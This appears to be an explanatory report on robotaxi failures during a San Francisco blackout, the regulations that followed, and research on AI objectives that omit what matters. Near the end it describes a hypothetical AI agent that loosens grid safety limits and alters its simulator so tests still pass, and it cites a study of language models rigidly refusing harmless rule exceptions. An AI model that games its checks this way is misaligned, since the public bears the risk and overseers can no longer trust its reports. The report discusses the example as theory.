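| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
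| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of robotaxi problems reach their peak |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it may have stopped for the fire engines rather than a signal. Waymo doesn't explain why the requests rose at about 5 p.m. Evening traffic and nightfall are both plausible causes, as the sun sets shortly before five in San Francisco in late December.

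Cars remained on the streets after the service was suspended. Empty cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross dark intersections to reach a depot, and some cars were already waiting for an answer. This probably explains why most of the complaints came after 5:55, although some people may have reported a car long after it stopped.

### What the figure of 1,593 stops measures

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

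Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Those figures are nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. There were 1.9 stops per car on average, but some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

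The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports the number of stops correctly, but it also states that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, which omits the ones that people had to collect. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, while SFCTA reports at least 63. Both numbers fit Waymo's percentage, because 4% of 1,593 is about 64.

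Waymo argues that the total of 1,593 stops does not indicate its effect on traffic, because some of the cars may have stopped for congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary delay such as a crowded merge. The company adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. These are fair objections to treating every stop as a failure at a dark signal. They also mean that dividing the stops by the 7,000 dark signals Waymo says its cars crossed would not give a reliable failure rate.

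The missing durations are a bigger problem, because a car that waits two minutes in traffic is counted the same as one that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours in total, but the true figure could be several times higher. Waymo disclosed the number of stops voluntarily but claims confidentiality for the detailed stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the commission, so the city cannot see where each car stopped or for how long.

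### What the city's records add

The city found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted several calls about the same problem as one incident and left out complaints that gave no location. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter involved more than one robotaxi. The city's breakdown by source adds up to 45, probably because a few incidents reached it through more than one channel.

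Reports about robotaxis were seven times as high as the week before, while calls to 911 rose by only about 40% over the daily average, so a general increase in complaints would not account for most of the rise in robotaxi reports. However, one ordinary Saturday is a weak baseline, and people may be quicker to report a stopped car during a blackout.

SFMTA believes its records significantly undercount incidents, because staff put helping people before paperwork. Seven of the 42 reports describe Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Traffic controllers heard about more such cases that nobody wrote down. First responders documented moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, whereas Waymo knew of two.

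The fire department's three cases are the clearest evidence of harm to emergency work. In one, an ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city does not report what happened to the patient, so the record shows a serious delay but not an injury. At the Grant Avenue fire, the first crew arrived four minutes after the call, but the stranded car blocked a later crew. By then, the city had sent two messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

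Dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had also failed in June 2025, so its slow response was a known weakness six months before the blackout. During an earlier activation of the city's emergency operations center that month, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

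The city concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. It considers this less important than preparing for a larger fleet or a worse disaster. Those possibilities are a sound reason to plan, but a company facing expensive new duties can reasonably ask how much of the disruption it caused. Waymo and the city could work out much of this by comparing when and where each car stopped with the records of fire engines, ambulances and buses.

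### Two diagnoses

Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The filings support most of this. The cars crossed thousands of intersections where the traffic signals were out, and Waymo says they stalled when remote operators took longer to answer their requests for help. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

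The problem lay in the software as well as in management. Engineers had programmed the cars to wait for staff to answer their requests, even during a blackout. The same number of staff would have had less to do if the cars had sent fewer requests, and Waymo has since changed the software to reduce them.

Koopman's criticism that Waymo suspended service too late is harder to answer. Waymo took about 55 minutes to do so after requests surged, and every new trip in that time could produce more requests. Suspending service earlier would have taken cars away from some people who needed them. One resident told Fortune he had ordered an Uber to the airport because his train station was closed. But people who can't get a robotaxi may find another ride, and they have more options than an ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled car.

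In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, offered three possible explanations for the stalls and labeled them speculation. The blackout might have cut the wireless connection between the cars and Waymo's staff. The staff might have sent advice that the cars' software would not accept. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning the cars' requests when there were more than its staff could handle.

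Waymo's later filing makes a general loss of connection unlikely, because it describes staff answering late rather than being unable to reach the cars. It neither confirms nor rules out rejected advice. The third explanation fits best. Smith noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered would matter. If staff answer the fourth and fifth cars in a line of five first, neither can move until someone helps the car in front. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that the company saw room for improvement here too.

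The blackout was foreseeable, though Waymo called it a "novel challenge". Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by driverless cars. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies". Smith has also argued for years that a car should not count as fully able to handle its own failures if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane. The question is whether such a stop achieves what engineers call a minimal risk condition.

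### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to prepare for blackouts. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. A request from one car could indicate either a broken light or a citywide outage, but 50 requests from different neighborhoods within a few minutes clearly indicate an outage. The alert should let staff respond sooner than they did on December 20.

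The second change lets Waymo mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then have more context for interpreting their surroundings, so they send fewer requests for confirmation. This directly addresses the problem of many cars acting the same way at once, because hundreds of them no longer need separate confirmation of the same blackout.

The drawback is that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the share of requests that staff refused, so the protection the checks provided is unclear. If staff approved virtually every request, removing the checks makes little difference to safety. If they refused one in 100, 2,000 requests would have included 20 crossings that a person thought unsafe, which the software now has to recognize by itself.

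Both changes are also specific to dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might request help because of rubble, broken pavement or people in the road, and an alert that counts requests about signals could miss these. A car that has lost its data connection cannot receive a regional marker.

At a hearing on March 2, Waymo told the supervisors that it had also changed how its operations team responds to outages and improved staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, and according to SFCTA, it also would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support infrastructure was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

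Robotaxis continued to interfere with emergency crews after the January changes. On March 1 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In July first responders in San Francisco were still raising concerns about blocked emergency routes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). These reports are weak evidence about how the fleet would handle another blackout, because neither change was meant to help a car recognize an emergency scene. A proper test would require another large outage, after which Waymo would have to publish the number of requests, the waiting times and the length of each stop.

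### California's 30-second and two-minute rules

California had passed a law on some of these problems before the blackout. AB 1777, enacted in 2024, set duties for driverless-car companies that began on July 1, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues their permits, wrote them into its own rules in April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints, sets two time limits:

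- A company must answer its emergency hotline within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the status of the cars and be able to immobilize one, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. The same limit applies to a two-way voice device on each car.
- Within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message can identify the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates, and it must include an initial duration.

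The second limit applies to the company's instruction; the cars have no deadline to leave. The California DMV's draft rules had defined the avoidance area differently, and some commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law. The department agrees with them in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and changes its wording to match the law. It still states in its press release that any car inside the zone must leave, and that violations may lead to a restricted or suspended permit.

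This could have made a difference at the Grant Avenue fire. The city sent its first message at 5:32 p.m., so Waymo would have had to instruct its fleet by 5:34, two minutes before the first fire crew arrived. A car a few blocks away could have turned around, but one already stuck waiting for remote assistance might have stayed where it was even after receiving the instruction.

The hotline rule looks easier to meet. The 31 calls on December 20 came to about six an hour, which a few people could answer if they had no other work. But Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its hotline answers. A company would do better to give the hotline its own staff, so that requests from cars don't delay answers to the fire department. Answering quickly also may not be enough. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said at the March hearing that remote operators are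 sometimes unable to move a car even after firefighters reach them.

Geofencing works better for a burning building than for a citywide blackout. If officials had drawn a zone around the whole area without power, every car inside would have had to drive through more dark intersections to get out. In an emergency that large, ordering cars to park out of the way might work better than ordering them to leave. Cities also have to request the connection in advance, because a company has 30 business days to set it up after an official asks.

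The DMV's new reporting rules could leave out most of the 1,593 stops in December. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization", including its length, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. But the definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a street for 20 minutes, receives advice from remote assistance and drives on does not count. At most about 64 of the December stops would qualify. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to include these reports when they apply for a deployment permit, so the department may judge a fleet on a small fraction of its stops.

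Until April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit if it found a problem. It can now also limit the company's fleet size, hours or territory. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, although California Assembly staff point out that no specific penalty follows.

### On-scene help and penalties from 2028

AB 1777 did not require companies to send anyone to a stranded car. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argues on the cities' behalf that local emergency crews can be left to deal with the car. SB 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, will require companies to send someone, starting July 1, 2028.

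From then on, a company must immediately send a technician when an emergency official asks for one, or when a car is blocking traffic and needs on-site help. If a failure in a shared system is likely to immobilize a substantial number of a company's cars in one area, the law also requires the company to immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in. The December backlog would probably qualify, since all the cars depended on the same remote assistance, though Waymo could argue that the power company's equipment was the cause.

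City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue for up to $5,000 for each violation of these duties, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. At 5:28 p.m. on December 20, city staff first called about the car blocking the ambulance, so the larger penalty would have applied only if the car was still in the way after 5:58. At 5:55 staff were still asking when Waymo's team would arrive.

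Even if all three of the fire department's cases had exceeded the limit, the larger penalties would have totaled at most $30,000. Waymo was on pace for more than 14 million rides in 2025, so the threat of a smaller fleet or a restricted permit probably matters more to it than the fines.

Two provisions have gaps. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but each company estimates that number itself, and one that does not expect a citywide blackout could plan for too few. Staff must also be able to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control has cut off the car. This exception is reasonable, since staff cannot advise a car they cannot reach, but an earthquake could easily cause such a failure, and the exception leaves open what the car should then do by itself.

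The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had questioned Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines. Those operators guide the cars but do not drive them, so the final text does not appear to cover them. Waymo's product manager, Chinmay Jain, said their location made no difference in the blackout, which is consistent with a shortage of people to answer requests.

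Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to the April version of the bill as rigid and prescriptive, and preferred rules based on performance. The 30-minute threshold in the final law is close to a performance rule, since it penalizes a long obstruction whatever its technical cause. The objection applies better to the requirement to send a technician, who could make a wasted trip if the car drives off a minute later.

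San Francisco asked the commission to go further than either law and require joint drills, data on individual stops, and emergency plans that grow with fleet size. In a filing two weeks earlier, Waymo had argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address, because the company had already identified improvements. Waymo may well have solved the dark-signal problem, but the city's argument is stronger for the next disaster, which its request is about and which may cause a different surge.

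### Federal pressure without a federal rule

In a letter to driverless-car developers on July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which regulates vehicle safety nationwide, described a clear pattern of cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, so developers cannot dismiss such an incident just because nothing malfunctioned.

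The letter calls for action but sets no response time or technical requirement. NHTSA asked for meetings by the end of the month and said it would use its existing enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. The agency is also drafting its first major guidance for autonomous vehicle developers since 2017 and has started work on performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

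Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, has introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in Congress. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that supporters expect it to create nationwide standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency operations.

National standards would spare companies from following different rules in every state, but federal law may override some of California's existing requirements. The legal blog Inside Global Tech identifies the requirement for a two-way voice device as one possible conflict, because the federal government largely regulates vehicle design. If a court struck down that requirement, a firefighter beside a stalled car would depend more on the telephone hotline.

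## Theory of how a system should act when its objective may not apply

Waymo's engineers could adjust the cars after the San Francisco blackout because they had seen what went wrong. The next disaster may involve something nobody has seen, and designers cannot write a specific rule for that in advance. Theorists have studied what a system should do when it has no such rule, mostly in simplified models where they can prove results. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote three of the most relevant papers.

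### What optimization does to omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers included only revenue and quality in the objective, partly because well-being is hard to measure. The numbers below are invented but follow these rules.

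| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the feed helps at first, because revenue rises a lot while diversity and well-being fall only a little. Later, total value falls while the objective keeps rising, so a manager who watched only the objective would see steady improvement.

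Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe these trade-offs with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of an attribute = (gain in total value per extra unit) ÷ (resources used per extra unit)

At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being has a sensitivity of 0.08, so moving resources to revenue is worthwhile. As revenue grows, its sensitivity falls and the sensitivity of well-being rises.

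The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being fall only to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continued optimization, by any method, can make the loss arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, roughly speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. However bad an outcome someone names, continued optimization will lead to a worse one if that attribute can fall far enough.

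### Which conditions routing and pricing systems meet

A navigation app's usual objective does not include how dangerous a road is. In a wildfire, a faster route can be less safe, and the driver can die on it. The app then meets the conditions about trade-offs and about how far an omitted attribute, in this case safety, can fall.

The theorem describes endless optimization, but a navigation app chooses from a fixed set of roads, cannot reduce a trip below zero minutes, and stops when the driver arrives. The theorem therefore doesn't predict unlimited losses from the app, although one bad recommendation can kill someone.

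Surge pricing fits the theorem less well than content ranking does. Its formula omits riders' ability to pay and the danger to drivers, and the result can be very bad for someone who cannot get away. But surge pricing stops raising fares once supply matches demand, while a company can keep optimizing the same feed for years.

A disaster can also change the sensitivities overnight, faster than the decline in the model, so an objective that included the right attributes before the disaster may omit the most important one afterward.

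### Updating the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves unchanged every attribute that its objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. In the second, a person looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals and keeps the objective, changes it or switches the robot off.

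This alone guarantees very little. Between two checks, the robot could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its objective, so the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately, which produces no benefit. To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only when this serves its objective. A person can then guarantee improvement by always including the most sensitive attributes in the objective, provided the robot does not change the world too much between checks.

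That condition depends on the robot's speed and the time between checks. In the London Bridge attack, Uber suspended surge pricing 22 minutes after the first police tweet. If a formula could raise the multiplier by 0.1 per minute, it could add 2.2 in that time. A company could hold the increase to 0.44 by limiting the formula to 0.02 per minute, even if its staff could not respond faster.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

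Staff may be slow to notice that an objective no longer applies, so it would help if the software allowed for this possibility itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer thinks of grass and dirt but not of lava. The method has four steps:

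1. The designer writes an objective that works well in a design environment without lava.
2. The software considers many candidates for the true objective. For each one, it calculates how good the robot's behavior in the design environment would be if that candidate were correct.
3. It assumes that a competent designer would probably write an objective that leads to good behavior there, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate is.
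4. It plans a route that does as well as possible under the worst of a sample of probable candidates.

The assumption in step 3 has a simple form:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the resulting behavior in the design environment)

A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Candidates that value grass differently assign different values to the robot's behavior, so the written objective helps distinguish them. The design environment has no lava, so candidates that differ only in how they value lava assign the same value to the behavior. The written objective therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the software remains uncertain about it.

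Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on small grid maps. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed the written objective literally could drive through the lava, while a robot using the method reliably avoided it when given a direct lava indicator. In a harder test, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square, and the method still helped. It worked less well when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the method then had to infer an objective based on the raw measurements from behavior planned on the sorted map.

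Designers can also supply more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes writing a separate objective for each of several environments and then inferring the true objective they have in common. A navigation company could write one for rush hour, one for a flood and one for a wildfire. The software would then have more information about danger, but only in the kinds of disasters the designers thought to include.

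### Choosing between two routes

Suppose route A takes 20 minutes but has a feature that never appeared during design, such as thick smoke. Route B takes 35 minutes and has only familiar features. The software estimates a 0.1 probability that the smoke is as bad as a 1,000-minute delay and a 0.9 probability that it is harmless.

expected cost of A = 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 minutes

Route B is better, at 35 minutes. If the probability p of smoke is unknown, route A is better only if 20 + 1,000p is less than 35, so p must be below 1.5%. The result depends heavily on how bad we guess smoke to be. If it were as bad as a 10,000-minute delay, the threshold would fall to 0.15%.

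Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this kind of average because it gives the same answer as planning with a single average objective, and so ignores how uncertain the software is. Their worst-case planner would compare 1,020 minutes for route A with 35 for route B and choose B. It would do so however unlikely the harm was, as long as at least one candidate in the sample treated route A as harmful.

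The two methods can disagree. If p is 1%, route A has the lower expected loss, at 30 minutes. But a worst-case planner that draws 50 candidates would reject route A about 40% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one candidate treats the smoke as harmful.

### Confident errors

These calculations help only if the software detects that a feature is new. The closed road in Bel Air may have looked like any other empty road, with nothing unfamiliar to trigger caution. Amodei and colleagues warn that machine-learning systems in new conditions often perform badly but with high confidence. They describe software that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly certain that a region needs more electricity. A safety check that relies on machine learning can fail in the same way, without warning.

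One standard correction is to give more weight to old records that resemble the new conditions. If smoky roads made up 0.1% of the design data but 20% of trips today, each smoky record would count 200 times. With only ten such records, a few unusual trips could distort the result, and with none the method cannot work. The method also assumes that the right response to a given input has not changed. Amodei and colleagues point out that this assumption is untestable. It fails, for example, when a road is empty because the police have closed it.

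They also discuss methods that estimate how often a model is wrong without access to the right answers. Such a method could detect a high risk of error even when it could not correct the predictions, although it too relies on assumptions about the errors.

A system that detects a problem must still decide what to do next. The natural response is to ask a person, but there may be no time, or the system may be unable to identify the right question. Amodei and colleagues suggest gathering information to clarify the situation, as a robot might move closer to a speaker it cannot hear. A navigation app could check for recent police reports before sending hundreds of drivers down a suspiciously empty road. Amodei and colleagues also mention methods that restrict a system to actions from which it can always return to safety. For a driver, that might mean avoiding a canyon road with no place to turn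 around.

### Gaps in contracts and how people fill them

People also work under incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) returns to the box-moving robot that knocks over a vase. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, even though the contract had no term about vases.

Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, covering every possibility would cost too much, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting to settle the matter when they know more. For example, parties who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably do not intend to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, even though their agreement looks complete.

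Courts fill such gaps with implied terms, and shared norms fill many of them informally. The worker expects to pay for a broken vase, lose future jobs or feel ashamed, but the robot acts only on its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that reliable systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them.

A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. Breaking a vase to deliver boxes may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, but it may not be if those patients consider the vase sacred. Similarly, few people would read a delivery contract as requiring a driver to continue through a tornado to meet the day's targets.

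Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use economic research to explain how targets can weaken such norms. A strong reward for something measurable can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed so that it does not neglect cooperative driving.

The comparison with contracts has limits in an emergency. A court can take months to decide what an agreement implied, while a robotaxi has to act within seconds. Norms may also be in dispute, as they are with surge pricing. Even so, longer objectives will still have gaps, as longer contracts do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this view to large language models, whose developers sometimes train them on a written set of principles called a constitution. It calls for rigorous ways to measure how such principles change a model's behavior.

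### Crossing a solid line for an ambulance

Traffic rules also fail to anticipate some situations. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) considers a robotic car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle, with a sidewalk on one side and a continuous line on the other. If the car strictly obeyed the rules, it could be stuck there for hours. A human driver would probably cross the line briefly and return. Some exceptions are already written into the law, such as a French rule quoted in the paper that vehicles must stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency".

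*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car that must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car prefers to reach the right-hand lane, much more strongly in an emergency. It also strongly prefers not to be honked at, which happens if it crosses a solid line. The car has to infer an emergency from a siren.

The simulation starts with a 12.5% probability of an emergency. In the car's model, the probability of hearing a siren is 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises the probability of an emergency to 50%. Hearing it again raises that probability to 87.5% if the situation has not changed.

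Constant and colleagues ran seven combinations of line markings and emergencies, with ten decisions in each. When the line was solid, the car stayed in its lane if there was no emergency and crossed, despite being honked at, if there was an emergency throughout. When the line was dashed, it crossed whether or not there was an emergency.

This shows that a system can represent a rule and its exception together. It is weak evidence about real driving, because Constant and colleagues set the preferences by hand to illustrate the idea, and the car did not learn from experience. The only penalty for crossing was the noise. A real car would also have to check for a cyclist or an oncoming truck.

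The expected response also varies by country. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of driving tests for AI models, the expected response to an ambulance in Britain is to pull left if this is safe. In China, it is to help create a corridor. In India, it is to move toward the left curb and keep at least 50 meters away, and the law allows up to six months in prison for obstruction. A company therefore cannot simply copy one city's exceptions to another.

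A car should be able to cross a lane marking to let an ambulance pass if it has no lawful way to make room and the space beyond the line is clear. A brief and careful crossing can save a life and may harm nobody. Permission to break a minor rule should not cancel the rules that protect people, so the car still should not hit a pedestrian to make room.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Fixed rules are easier to test, and they let firefighters and other drivers predict what a car will do. They also work quickly, as with Waze's instruction to avoid evacuation zones, which does not require the app to weigh the danger of each street. But a car can obey the law and still drive badly. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) tests a simulated car that follows only the strict legal requirements. It stays in the passing lane after overtaking and turns in front of traffic, and according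 to the paper it would fail a driving test.

Software with more general abilities can be just as rigid. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared language models with 303 people on cases where following a rule seemed pointless or harmful. In one case, flour cost one cent more than the spending limit a friend had set. The models almost always refused to make an exception, while people were more willing to make one when the violation was smaller. The study covered everyday choices, so it does not show how newer models or a robotaxi would behave in a disaster.

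Discretion lets a system respond to cases its designers did not anticipate, but it also creates new ways to fail. Software that can break rules in an emergency may do so when there is no emergency, and thousands of cars running the same software could make the same mistake. An unsuitable fixed rule can also affect a whole fleet, but engineers can at least read it and change it.

A compromise is to specify in advance which rules override others. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes systems that rank ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic laws, and traffic laws above local customs. When rules conflict, the system follows the higher-ranked one and can record why it broke the other, so that someone can check the decision later. But a strict ranking could allow a dangerous illegal maneuver for a tiny reduction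 in some other risk, so it needs a threshold for how large the benefit must be.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to limit a system's discretion. They distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as many rules do. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-based objective will produce catastrophic results. Random or simple behavior would be safe under the same conditions, because the danger comes from the system's skill at finding extreme ways to score well.

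One example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective penalizes outages and rewards passing simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A navigation app cannot rewrite its own tests, so this problem applies more to advanced agents than to the systems that failed in past disasters.

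### The case against caution

Cautious planning requires some description of what might matter. Inverse reward design can work without a lava detector, but only if the robot's measurements distinguish lava from dirt and its candidate objectives include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that describing terrain only by its color values would probably make the method fail, because no simple weighting of colors would capture what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the assumptions as modest, requiring only initial probabilities for the candidate objectives and a feasible way to update them. For a disaster, choosing those initial probabilities may be most of the difficulty.

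Marklund and colleagues argue that designers could not solve it by supplying more information in advance. Their theorem sets a minimum:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable value and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If those values are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers would need to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by treating each outcome as a long record of future events that might take terabytes to specify. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though they argue that relaxing this assumption is unlikely to help much.

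Learning the objective from people's choices doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a constructed example that slightly confusing what people want with how they usually get it can lead to severe errors. For instance, drivers choose empty roads to get home sooner, but software might wrongly infer that they value empty roads for their own sake.

Caution can still be useful without a perfect list. A system only needs to recognize that one option is much less familiar than another and that the familiar one is acceptable. In the two-route example, caution wastes 15 minutes if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reasonable delay to accept to avoid a possible catastrophe.

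Caution is more likely to make a system useless when everything is unfamiliar. If smoke covers every road, a rule to avoid smoke leaves no route at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot would avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A routing system might likewise avoid an emergency lane that officials have just opened. Marklund and colleagues partly answer this concern by proving that a limited system with an imperfect objective can do better than one that does nothing useful, so there are options between full optimization and switching off. For example, a company could let its software keep suggesting routes but stop it from sending everyone down the same new one.

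Doing nothing also has consequences. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box, and the same is true of a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can hide these consequences. If the software assigns a value of zero to staying where it is, it will tend to stay put whenever it is very uncertain. In the grid tests, a reference point based on typical behavior in the design environment worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the design maps, but a disaster may not resemble the design environment.

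The better approach is to estimate the expected loss from staying put in the same way as for every other option. Suppose the driver in the two-route example is at home, the fire has a 30% chance of reaching the house, and the familiar route B now has a 12% chance of being cut off. If either event is as bad as a 1,000-minute delay, the expected loss is 300 minutes for staying and 155 for route B. It is still 120 for route A, where the smoke is unfamiliar, so route A is now the best choice.

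## Experiments and field records on detecting abnormal conditions

In the example of the smoky road, the driver's software had already identified the smoke as unfamiliar. A real system has to detect unusual inputs from its data, and it also has to determine whether its objective still applies. A concert can make the inputs unusual while the objective remains right, and during an evacuation the objective can be wrong even though the inputs look normal.

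Most research is about unusual inputs, because engineers can look for them by comparing new data with old. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) points out that knowing an input is unfamiliar does little to help predict how the system will perform on it. He argues that neural networks often lose accuracy gradually as inputs become less familiar, so an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad decision.

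### Scores for a single input

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest of these probabilities as a confidence score and treated a low score as a warning. The score can be misleading by itself. For example, their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

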